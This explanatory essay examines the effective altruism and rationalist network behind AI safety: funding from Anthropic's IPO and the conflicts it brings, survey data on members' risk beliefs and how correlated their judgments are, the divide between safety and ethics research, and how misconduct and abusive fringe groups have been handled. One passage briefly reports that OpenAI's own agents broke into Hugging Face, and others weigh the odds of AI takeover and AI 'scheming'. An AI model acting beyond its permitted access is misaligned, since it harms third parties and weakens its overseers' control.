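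Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope to attract donors among the company's 5,300 employees. Many gifts will sit in donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can recommend grants at any time but never have to. Still, even a small share would matter. If a tenth of the employees' pledges and match went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $700 million a year, about two-fifths of what philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026.

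Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that the figure is a projection from a model and that nobody has promised the money. Berger has a stake in the forecast, because Coefficient hopes to advise some of these donors.

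In an essay, abrahamrowe wrote that the mood in May 2026 was uncomfortably like that of 2022. Abrahamrowe calls Anthropic a legitimate company and does not suspect fraud, but complains that people now spend more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good, and that the community keeps pushing its members towards well-paid jobs in San Francisco. One reader agreed that it had become harder to tell who was sincere. Another thought abrahamrowe had misread an ordinary disagreement about how to do the most good as moral decline.

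### Does this money silence critics?

Williams thinks effective altruism is too close to AI companies to stop them and wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. Donations could create such closeness even if no donor ever complained to a charity about a report. Suppose that many Anthropic employees give to groups that test AI systems and few give to groups that want to shut the company down. The testers can then hire more people, publish more and train more newcomers. After some years, most experts on AI safety would work for organisations whose donors grow richer when Anthropic does, even if every donor and expert were honest.

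The connection predates the stock-market listing. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, Moskovitz took part, and FTX invested about $500 million the next year. So the people behind SFF, Coefficient and the Future Fund had all invested in the company. AsiaOne reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. They no longer have a personal financial reason to protect Anthropic, but the non-profit still has more to give away when the share price rises.

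Other critics have looked at particular organisations. In late 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, called on AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replied that many of the Forum's members share funders and staff with one another and with the industry. For instance, the chief executive of Guidelight had worked at OpenAI, CSET and Longview Philanthropy. Crozier (2026) had made a similar accusation in a conservative newspaper in September, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

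Such careers are hard to avoid in a field of little more than a thousand people, and an evaluator needs staff who know how companies build their models. Overlapping careers show that people know each other, but not that anyone has softened a finding. Sometimes an evaluator could instead be suspected of being too harsh. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's own agents at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Stan, Redwood depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, whose main donors invested in OpenAI's rival. Those donors would have no financial reason to want a gentle report.

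People inside the movement disagree about whether the money has changed anyone. Ben West, replying to abrahamrowe, said he knew of few convincing examples. The people he had met who did questionable work at AI companies seemed to him to have held unusual views before they arrived. Another commenter answered that an intelligent person corrupted by money would also have thoughtful reasons that were hard to dismiss, so the evidence West wanted would rarely exist. Nick Laing, who works in global health in Uganda, suggested giving somewhat less weight to the opinions of people with money at stake while still answering their arguments.

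Carlsmith faced the problem himself when he left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. He believes that the technology Anthropic is building has at least a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity's future, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He also thinks Anthropic might reach a point where it should drop out of the race.

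A reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares that lose value if his work suggests that a model is unsafe. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and most serious for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and power. He still planned to accept the shares for now, partly to donate a great deal, but also for security, freedom in his later career and money for his family. He intended to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, and to give up the shares if he later decided that he should.

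Another employee replied that the value of their shares hardly affected their judgement, and that they worried more about status, friendships and the wish to keep a good job. The reader pointed out that people are often unaware of what influences them. Both may be right, in which case giving up the shares would remove only part of the bias.

Carlsmith's candour makes him easier to trust, but it doesn't show how he would vote if stopping a product cost him a fortune. Outsiders could learn more from the grants, by checking over several years whether groups that demand binding limits on Anthropic grow more slowly than groups that help it test its models. Equal growth would be strong evidence against the accusation of bias. Slower growth would not prove bias, since donors may honestly think that demanding limits is less useful.

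One proposal is to pay safety staff in cash instead of shares. Carlsmith found this appealing, provided the cash matched what their colleagues earn. If safety researchers merely gave up their shares, they would earn much less than the people who make the models more powerful, and a talented engineer who cared about both safety and money would have a good reason to join those colleagues instead.

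## How closely tied and how like-minded the network is

Most people who answer surveys of these communities are fairly young, work with computers and read many of the same writers, but they differ widely over how dangerous AI is. People who share friends, funders and favourite essays tend to make the same mistakes, which makes any agreement among them hard to interpret.

### Who answers the surveys

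Nobody has a list of rationalists or effective altruists from which to draw a random sample, so surveys rely on volunteers. Turnout depends heavily on publicity. *ACX Survey Results 2025*, from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, covers 5,975 people, because every subscriber gets an email about the survey. LessWrong's survey for 2024 drew only 279, down from 3,083 in 2016, and its organiser said they had promoted it less than the year before. Another census was due to close in January 2026, but the latest results LessWrong lists are for 2024. The 2024 EA Survey had about 40% fewer respondents than the 2022 survey.

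In LessWrong's 2024 survey, 92% of respondents gave their sex at birth as male, 78% were white and not Hispanic, and half lived in the United States. Some 58% worked or studied in computing, including 15% in AI. Nearly two-thirds were atheists with no spiritual leanings, and 62% leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the results of an action determine whether it is right. Their average age was 32. Alexander's readers average 37.6, and *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* puts the average American respondent at 50.

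The communities differ more in their politics. In the 2024 EA Survey, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left, 7% called themselves libertarian and fewer than 5% were on the right. On LessWrong, 36% chose "liberal" and 28% "libertarian", and conservatives were rare there too.

The LessWrong survey also asked which communities people considered themselves members of.

| Community | Yes | Sort of | No |
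|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 45% | 42% | 12% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 33% | 38% | 29% |
| Effective altruism | 26% | 31% | 43% |
| AI alignment | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| Post-rationality | 3% | 9% | 88% |

Even in this group, fewer than half identified with LessWrong without qualification. A majority felt at least some attachment to effective altruism, but only about a quarter fully identified with it.

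Most respondents had loose ties to the community, mainly through reading. About 65% had never been to a LessWrong meetup, but 13% had found a job or an employee through the community, and 9% had been in a relationship with someone they met through it.

That minority is probably smaller among all readers, because keen users are more likely to fill in a long survey. 27% of respondents said that a post of theirs had reached LessWrong's front page, and the organiser did not believe this was true of users in general. The surveys also miss many people who have left, and probably many senior staff at AI companies. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* specifically invited people who consider themselves "rationalist adjacent", partly as a comparison group.

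### What they expect from AI

The median LessWrong respondent put the chance of a global catastrophe at 30%, but the middle half of answers ranged from 10% to 65%. The median date given for the Singularity was 2040, with the middle half of answers between 2032 and 2060.

A smaller survey reached people with more influence. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in work on existential risk. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

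| Question | Median | Middle half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI is 50% likely | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

The leaders agreed much more closely on when AGI would arrive than on how badly it might go. One reader compared their dates with an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, in which the middle half of median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The two surveys defined automation differently, and AI has improved so much since 2023 that many of those researchers probably now expect full automation sooner. But selection must explain some of the gap, since a person who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe now.

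Some of the disagreement about danger concerns what counts as a catastrophe. One respondent would not call it disempowerment if AIs were in charge but human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose control, which might not make the future bad. A few of these comments support Williams's complaint that effective altruists are too open to handing the future to AI, though others at the summit feared that outcome.

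In a discussion of the results, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover, so the same person could sound very alarmed or only moderately alarmed, depending on whether the question is about takeover or extinction.

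The leaders agreed most about the danger that people will use AI to seize power, with 43 of the 59 wanting more effort on it. They leaned slightly towards less effort on the field's traditional worry, AI that seizes power for itself. People who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more work on that second danger, and those who expected AGI later tended to want less.

A critic in the comments thought the event had partly produced its own consensus. The critic said the organisers had invited people who mostly shared their outlook, recommended memos by central figures, polled the guests and then reported that leaders agreed. The critic guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading any. Another reader named five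 groups with distinct views, including MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning. An attendee thought about half of them were decently represented.

### When agreement is weak evidence

People in a technical field have to rely on deference, which means adopting a belief because someone they trust holds it, without checking the argument themselves. Deference becomes a problem when others count the adopted belief as new evidence.

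Suppose Mira studies an argument for a month and puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and nine colleagues who trust her adopt her figure. A newcomer who hears "30%" from all ten becomes confident in it, and Mira may too when she finds that her colleagues agree with her.

A formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If *n* people make equally good estimates and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, the group is worth

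n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions. The reason is that averaging *n* unrelated guesses divides the variance of the error, a measure of how far it typically strays, by *n*. When people tend to err in the same direction, their mistakes no longer cancel out, and the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times larger than it would have been. With 20 people and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9.

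| Correlation between errors | 20 people | 59 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 59 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If r is the correlation between insiders' errors, their combined judgment can never be worth more than 1 ÷ r independent opinions, however many insiders join. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand insiders are worth about two independent opinions. Adding one equally capable outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise the total to about three.

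Nobody has measured *r* for AI safety. The wide range of answers at the summit doesn't show that it is low. Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is their own, and only the second part makes their answers differ. If all 59 leaders relied on the same mistaken assumption, it would push all their estimates up or down together without narrowing the range. The range does show that they are not all repeating one person's number.

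People can also defer to a majority that doesn't exist. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes two surveys by the technology company AE Studio, with about 375 respondents in total. The effective altruists among them predicted that their community would think well of longtermism, but they were themselves fairly evenly divided, leaning slightly against it.

Rationalists may be especially prone to agreeing without new evidence because many of them, influenced by Aumann's theorem, treat a lasting disagreement as a fault. Two friends who each move halfway towards the other's estimate end up agreeing without having learned anything about AI. One remedy is for people to give both the estimate they reached alone and the one they hold after hearing from others, so that listeners can count only the first.

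### One epistemic community?

To explain how such agreement sustains itself, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". Their study appeared in a 2024 special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power, which Hendrix (2024) discussed with its contributors in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

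The study is qualitative. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, it examines four places where the community recruits people and produces knowledge:

- web forums and careers advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- AI safety research papers
- prize competitions

Ahmed and her colleagues think that recruitment and research reinforce each other. They imagine a student who takes the familiar route from a campus group to a job, in this case building language models, and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make them safer. The community gains another researcher, whose work gives the next student more to read. Members also carry the community's assumptions into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations.

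This account of how people come to share assumptions is convincing and fits what is known about the forums, courses and grants. But it cannot show how much people agree, because it does not measure their beliefs, and anyone who studies a community where its members meet will notice what they have in common. The study also does not cover the rival circle of AI ethics researchers, who have their own conferences, mentors and funders. Some of what it describes may be true of any young academic field.

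### Disagreements that have lasted

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong, and concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but he met more opposition to it than he expected. Some of the experts criticized the community for being insular, thinking too little for itself and relying too much on theory.

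People who know each other's arguments well can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of about 2031 when Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* quoted him. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away. They could agree on how fast AI's test scores will rise and still disagree about AGI, because they differ on how well those scores predict AI's ability to do real work. In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the progress of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, so that year's results did not show which group is right about timing.

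People in the network have also long disagreed about working at AI companies. A summit respondent complained that most AI safety fellowships act as "internship programmes for the labs", and wanted more help for experienced people to start organisations. Another wanted much more work towards a pause in AI development, while some of McLean's experts considered such campaigns a mistake. Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite his fears about its technology, while PauseAI's supporters draw the opposite conclusion from similar fears.

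Many effective altruists take no side in these arguments. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) thinks that outsiders judge the movement by its loudest minority. She is a former diplomat who flew to California for the movement's 2017 conference. She writes that many members, including some in AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill everyone, and that much of the movement stays silent while politicians and journalists attack it. She gives no count, but the surveys make her claim plausible.

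Friends and former colleagues in the network have disagreed openly for years, which is good evidence that it does not enforce a single opinion. But very few members give very low estimates of the risk. Nobody at the summit put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 5%, whereas some of the experts and skilled forecasters in a tournament on existential risk put the chance of extinction from AI this century below one in a million. Extinction is a narrower outcome, but that cannot account for a gap of more than ten thousand times. Many of the network's arguments are between people who are worried and people who are terrified, and far fewer involve people who see nothing to worry about.

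### The gap between safety and ethics research

Researchers in AI ethics, who work on harms such as discrimination, could supply some of the missing criticism. Many of them think talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already harming. Some safety researchers reply that calls for "justice" are too vague for an engineer to act on.

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged relevant. These had 20,690 authors. About 45% of the papers used only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and fewer than 10% both.

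The main measure is homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people, calculated as the share of ties that join two members of the same group. For example, in a network of eight authors, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev might work on safety, while Eva, Finn, Gita and Hugo work on ethics.

| Kind of tie | Who has written together | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Within safety | Ana–Ben, Ana–Cleo, Ben–Cleo, Ana–Dev, Ben–Dev | 5 |
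| Within ethics | Eva–Finn, Finn–Gita, Gita–Hugo | 3 |
| Across | Dev–Eva, Dev–Finn | 2 |

Eight of the ten ties are within a group, so homophily is 80%. If ties formed at random, it would be about 43%, because only 12 of the 28 possible pairs are in the same group. Dev's co-authorships are the only ties between the two groups, so if he retired, the groups would be disconnected and homophily would rise to 100%.

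Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, homophily was 83%. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics, and the top 5% lay on 88%. Only 17% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the field labels. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised homophily to 91%.

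The divide is real, but the headline figure exaggerates it. An author's label comes from the papers they wrote, and those same papers create the ties. When two people write a safety paper together, it counts towards a safety label for both of them, so their labels are likely to match even if neither cares whom they work with. Roytburg and Miller's second network avoids most of this problem because it links papers that share an author and labels each paper by its own keywords. In that network, homophily was 71%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if authors ignored the boundary.

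The dependence on a few bridging authors is even less distinctive. With shuffled labels, the top 1% of authors still lay on 53% of the chains, almost as many as before. In most co-author networks, whatever the subject, a few prolific people connect the rest.

The study also covers far more people than the network around effective altruism. It counts 9,634 authors who wrote only about safety, while one estimate puts the whole AI safety workforce at about 1,100. Many of them presumably study topics such as defending software against misleading inputs, and may never have visited LessWrong. But the study leaves out forum posts and unreviewed papers, where much of the network's own research appears.

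### What insularity costs

Transformer, a news site that Coefficient Giving mainly funds, argues that the AI safety community escaped the problems of academia by giving up some of academia's strengths. For years most academics dismissed AI safety. The Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how you might feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Safety researchers built their own system of training, funding and publishing, in which a finding can reach every interested colleague within a day.

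Safety researchers outside universities had practical reasons for avoiding academic venues. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time for someone who expects AGI within a few years. Peer review in computer science is also poor, since overworked volunteers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. When the researcher David Krueger asked safety researchers why they stayed away, they also said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and that they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper.

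One drawback of a close-knit network is duplicated work. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, keep rediscovering existing methods. Members of such a network are also more likely to see what they expect to see. A group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" by AI systems with the ape-language experiments of about 50 years ago, in which devoted scientists read too much into their animals' behaviour. The researchers making this comparison took the danger of scheming seriously, and for that reason wanted the small, close-knit group studying it to meet stricter standards.

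Close ties also make it harder to find a neutral reviewer. METR, which tests advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder had worked at OpenAI, later became head of safety at a US government AI center, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith.

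Work done at universities would not automatically be more independent. The editors of the *First Monday* issue argue that the wealth and power of a few industrialists limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. Academia does, however, customarily have strangers check the work.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes writing that habit down as a code of eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. He argues that most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, whereas safety research has to show that a system will not do something, even when an adversary or the system itself is trying to hide the problem. This makes average performance a poor guide, in his view, because rare failures are what matter. The code would let outsiders inspect and challenge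 safety claims, but it would not certify any AI as safe. It would limit disclosure where details could be dangerous or commercially sensitive.

In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers against five criteria. Nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst-case results or tests by an adversary, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. With only ten papers in the sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also did all the scoring himself and had no comparison group, so the pilot cannot show that alignment research is worse on this point than the rest of machine learning, where independent replication may be just as scarce.

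Navaie expects the code to be hard to adopt, because a laboratory that is the only one following it will publish more slowly than its rivals. He suggests that conferences and funders could also apply the code. Coefficient Giving funds so much of the field that it could remove most of this disadvantage by making an outside check a condition of its research grants.

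## Misconduct and abusive groups where nobody is in charge

Nobody has the authority to judge an accusation of misconduct on behalf of all rationalists or effective altruists. Police and courts can deal with crimes, but people have improvised ways to handle much of the other misconduct, and some of these have failed badly.

In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, the political scientist Jo Freeman (1972) described a similar problem in the women's liberation movement, where many groups were proud of having no leaders. Freeman argued that these groups had leaders anyway, because people who meet for any length of time develop some structure, whatever they intend. If a group never writes down how it makes decisions, only people who know the unwritten rules can take part. These people are usually friends who talk between meetings. They need not be conspiring, and may not even notice that they are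 in charge, but because nobody appointed them, the group has no way to remove them. Journalists who wanted a spokeswoman also picked one themselves, and the movement could not replace her because it had not chosen her.

Much of this applies to the rationalist and longtermist network. Lightcone's team admitted people to its Berkeley office partly because they were in "good standing", which depended on what well-connected people thought of them. Reporters treated William MacAskill as the voice of effective altruism, though effective altruists had not elected him. But the network also contains ordinary charities with boards and employment contracts, and Habryka openly calls himself the dictator of LessWrong, so its users know who is responsible for how it is run.

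Freeman wanted groups to choose people for particular tasks, rotate those tasks, and make the people doing them accountable to those who chose them. This requires a list of people entitled to choose, which these communities don't have. If a man who owns a group house and introduces newcomers to employers is abusive, no board can dismiss him as a charity's board could dismiss a manager.

### Warnings, posts, panels and bans

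Most people start with a private warning. A woman tells her friends not to be alone with a certain man, and they tell theirs. This is quick and requires no proof, but newcomers, who are probably most at risk, have the fewest friends to warn them. The man may never hear the accusation and so never get to answer it. Someone who hears the warning from five people may not realise that all five heard it from one source.

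A public post reaches everyone at once and lets the accused reply. In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, published a long account of psychological harm there, and Leverage later held its own inquiry. For some posts, a volunteer interviews witnesses and writes up what they said, much as a journalist would. The volunteer acts as investigator, prosecutor and publisher, often without training in any of these roles, and the accusation stays online regardless of what anyone learns later.

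Some organisations have asked small panels to investigate complaints. In 2018 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) received complaints about Brent Dill, who led a group called Black Lotus. CFAR relied on a panel of its alumni and let him stay involved. After women publicly accused him of abuse later that year, CFAR barred him and published an account of its mistakes. A panel like this cannot compel anyone to talk, and in a small community its members may well know both the accuser and the accused.

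Event organisers can also refuse to let someone in. They can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs, because missing a conference is much less serious than going to prison. But a ban from one event doesn't bind the organisers of another, so a dangerous person can go to the next city's meetup if the first organisers keep their reasons to themselves. If they share names widely, though, an innocent person could lose their friends and career over one weak accusation.

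The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) paid staff to handle complaints. Julia Wise became its contact person in the 2010s, and a community health team later formed around her. Anyone can bring the team a concern. It can advise the person who complains, speak to the accused, ban someone from CEA's conferences and warn other organisers. It cannot dismiss another charity's employee or force a witness to speak.

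Confidentiality also limits the team. If a woman reports a colleague on condition that the team reveals nothing that would identify her, and nobody else was present at the incident, the team cannot put the accusation to him without breaking its promise. It can watch for further complaints, but to outsiders it will look as if the team knew and did nothing. The team also belongs to an organisation at the centre of the movement, so it sometimes has to judge people whom its own managers and funders know well.

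### Nonlinear

The 2023 dispute over Nonlinear shows how a public investigation works, because both sides published so much. Emerson Spartz and Kat Woods founded Nonlinear to help people start projects on AI risk. They travelled often and shared houses with the people who worked for them. Ben Pace, who had helped run the Lightcone office, interviewed former workers and others over several months and published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* on LessWrong in September 2023.

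Two former workers, whom Pace called Alice and Chloe, told him they had depended on their employers for almost everything and feared retaliation if they complained. Chloe's employers paid her $1,000 a month in cash and covered her housing, food and travel. Alice said that when she had covid abroad, she struggled to get anyone to bring her vegan food. Pace paid each woman $5,000. He told readers that he had sought out negative information and was not offering a balanced picture.

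Nonlinear asked for another week to collect its evidence. Pace refused, even after Spartz threatened to sue for libel, because he feared a delay would give the founders time to pressure his sources.

Nonlinear replied in December with an appendix of more than a hundred pages. It valued Chloe's total compensation at about $70,000 a year, denied that it had isolated anyone, and printed messages that it said showed Woods offering to get Alice food. It also attacked Alice's honesty. A pseudonymous writer, TracingWoodgrains, then argued in *Effective Aspersions* that a reporter who knows the accused has documents contradicting a claim should read them before publishing it, and that Pace had made a basic error by not doing so.

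TracingWoodgrains was right that Pace should have waited the week. Pace had already spent months on the post, and he could have checked the disputed messages without revealing anything new about his sources. But the documents did not refute the whole complaint. The two sides largely agreed on how much cash Chloe was paid but disagreed about what it meant. Flights and a room in a pleasant house may be worth tens of thousands of dollars, but an employee cannot save them to pay for somewhere else to live, and even someone who spent none of the cash would have $12,000 after a year.

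Nobody with authority over both sides ruled on the case. Readers who compared the two accounts could settle some points but had to decide whom to believe on the rest. Most people probably read only one account, and the accusation came out three months before the reply.

### The accusations of sexual misconduct in 2023

In February 2023 *Time* magazine reported that seven women connected with effective altruism had made accusations ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Some of them described a community where work, friendship and dating overlapped, so a woman who rejected a man might be rejecting someone with influence over her next job or grant. The following month Bloomberg published similar accusations from women in the Bay Area's rationalist circles.

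One of the women in *Time* had stayed at the home of a prominent effective altruist while she was being considered for a job, and said he had made sexual remarks to her. Later that month, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, announced that he was the man. He apologised and resigned from the board. Wise had known about the complaint since 2021, and acknowledged making mistakes in handling it. Effective Ventures hired a law firm to investigate.

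Wise also wrote that her team recognised some of the other cases and had already barred some of the accused from its events. This is to the team's credit, but people outside the team could see little of what it did, so a woman deciding whether to report an assault would not have known that it had ever acted on such a report.

Some users of the EA Forum objected that several of the accused had little to do with effective altruism. That may be true, but the movement has no formal membership, so the same could be said of almost anyone. The distinction also matters little to someone who met her attacker at an effective altruist's party. The articles established that women had made serious accusations and that at least one complaint had been handled badly, but seven accounts cannot show how common such behaviour was.

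### Groups at the edge of the community

Some of the worst harm happened in small groups that the wider community could see only from outside. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups, including Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians, along with others who remembered the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. They probably spoke more openly than they would have to a stranger, but Brennan also had personal reasons to be kind to some of them.

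Leverage Research hosted the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. Its researchers tried to work out a complete theory of psychology and practised on each other. They charted people's goals and beliefs, and had them resolve to tell the truth and then report what they "really" believed. Someone who reported not loving their partner might then end the relationship, though they had only been annoyed that day. Researchers later came to believe mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Eventually some researchers took the occult literally, and rival factions performed rituals against each other.

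Former members did not blame any one person for this. A trainer who made a colleague cry in a six-hour session might be losing sleep over the panic attacks her own sessions had caused.

The source of trouble was much more obvious at Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Dill taught that people were selfish and constantly deceived themselves and others, and he claimed to see their hidden motives. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, he asked several others to talk to the person about it. If three of them agreed with the objection and one took his side, he sent only that one, so the critic would think the group supported him. His accusers say he pushed them into sex and drug use, but one former member told Brennan the worst harm was years of being unable to trust anybody.

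Several conditions recurred in these groups:

- Many members had nowhere else to go. They were ill, unemployed or estranged from their families, and could barely afford rent in the Bay Area.
- The group supplied work, housing, friends and sometimes therapy, so leaving meant losing all of them together.
- Members spent hours analysing each other's motives. One recalled tense ten-hour conversations about what it meant to eat the last chip.
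- They believed that the fate of the world depended on them, but had no definite task at which they could succeed or fail.
- They heard few outside opinions. Leverage's research groups even kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier ones could not correct the rest.

Moral arguments made some of this worse. Dill persuaded followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he recovered from depression. Anyone who judges actions by their results might then conclude that no sacrifice of time, money or sex was too great if it helped him recover. The argument has the same form as the case for spending money on a tiny reduction in extinction risk, except that Dill was estimating the value of sacrifices that benefited him.

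Some vulnerable and idealistic people did well in these communities. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and out of work when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got out of bed by telling himself that the whole future depended on his learning to program. Other residents helped him learn, and he became a programmer who donates to charity. Another member of a healthy group remembered helping someone immigrate and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

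Brennan concludes that groups stay healthy when their activities bring them into contact with the outside world. Like Leverage, CFAR studied people's minds, but it mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and dropped techniques that did not seem to help. Within Leverage, the group that developed a cryptocurrency was more functional than the groups that spent their days on each other's psychology. The comparison within Leverage is the most informative because both kinds of group had the same parent organisation and much the same beliefs. But it was not an experiment, and steadier people may have preferred to work on the cryptocurrency. Everyone interviewed also already knew which groups had gone wrong.

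Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have several friends who are not rationalists, and to stay in touch with anyone they know in a troubled group without making them defend it. This advice is sensible whatever the exact cause. Members of Leverage found themselves apologising for their employer at parties, so they went to fewer and became more isolated. Private warnings about a group can also isolate its members if people respond by avoiding everyone in it.

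### The criminal cases

The "Zizians" are a group that other people named after Jack LaSota, who blogged as Ziz. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. The report describes the members as very bright young computer scientists who seem to hold radical views on subjects such as veganism, gender identity and AI.

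Reporters link the group to six deaths, but that does not mean its members committed six murders. Two of the dead were members. One died in 2022 during an attack on Curtis Lind, a California landlord, and the other died in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025. The remaining four were Lind, who was killed in 2025 before he could testify about the attack; Richard and Rita Zajko, a Pennsylvania couple; and David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent who died in the Vermont shootout.

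On 24 June 2026 Pennsylvania prosecutors announced they had charged the couple's daughter, Michelle Zajko, with murdering them on New Year's Eve 2022. VTDigger (2026), a Vermont news site, quotes the district attorney as saying "We don't have a smoking gun". He said the case rested on many pieces of evidence collected over years. He believes she did not act alone but does not know who else was involved. A neighbour's camera recorded a car arriving shortly before midnight and a voice shouting what sounded like "Mom".

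Zajko had already denied the killings in a 20-page open letter, which CBS News covered in *Daughter of Pennsylvania couple who died says in new "open letter" she didn't kill her parents*. In court filings she has suggested that her father may have shot her mother and then himself. Police found two cartridge cases near the bodies but no gun, which is hard to reconcile with that account unless somebody took the gun away.

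Federal prosecutors have charged Teresa Youngblut with murdering Maland, and the Department of Justice has filed notice that it will seek the death penalty. Youngblut pleaded not guilty. In July, *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026) reported that the defence was questioning the accuracy of law enforcement's accounts of the shooting. A hearing on 28 September was the first in the case for more than a year (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

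LaSota faces a federal charge in Maryland of illegally possessing a gun while a fugitive. The Associated Press reported that her lawyer told the judge there was reason to believe she was mentally incompetent to stand trial, and that the judge ordered an evaluation. In November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself.

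| Defendant | Charge | Stage when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents (Pennsylvania) | Charged in June 2026; denies it |
| Michelle Zajko | False statements to buy guns, one of them allegedly used in the Vermont shooting (federal) | Had not appeared in court by June 2026 |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of David Maland (federal) | Not guilty plea; hearing in September 2026 |
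| Jack LaSota | Gun possession by a fugitive (federal) | Representing herself, November 2026 |
| LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | Trespassing, gun and drug offences (Maryland) | Awaiting trial in June 2026 |

As of the last reports, none of these cases had led to a conviction, and the table lists no charge against LaSota for killing anyone. California prosecutors have separately charged Maximilian Snyder with murdering Lind.

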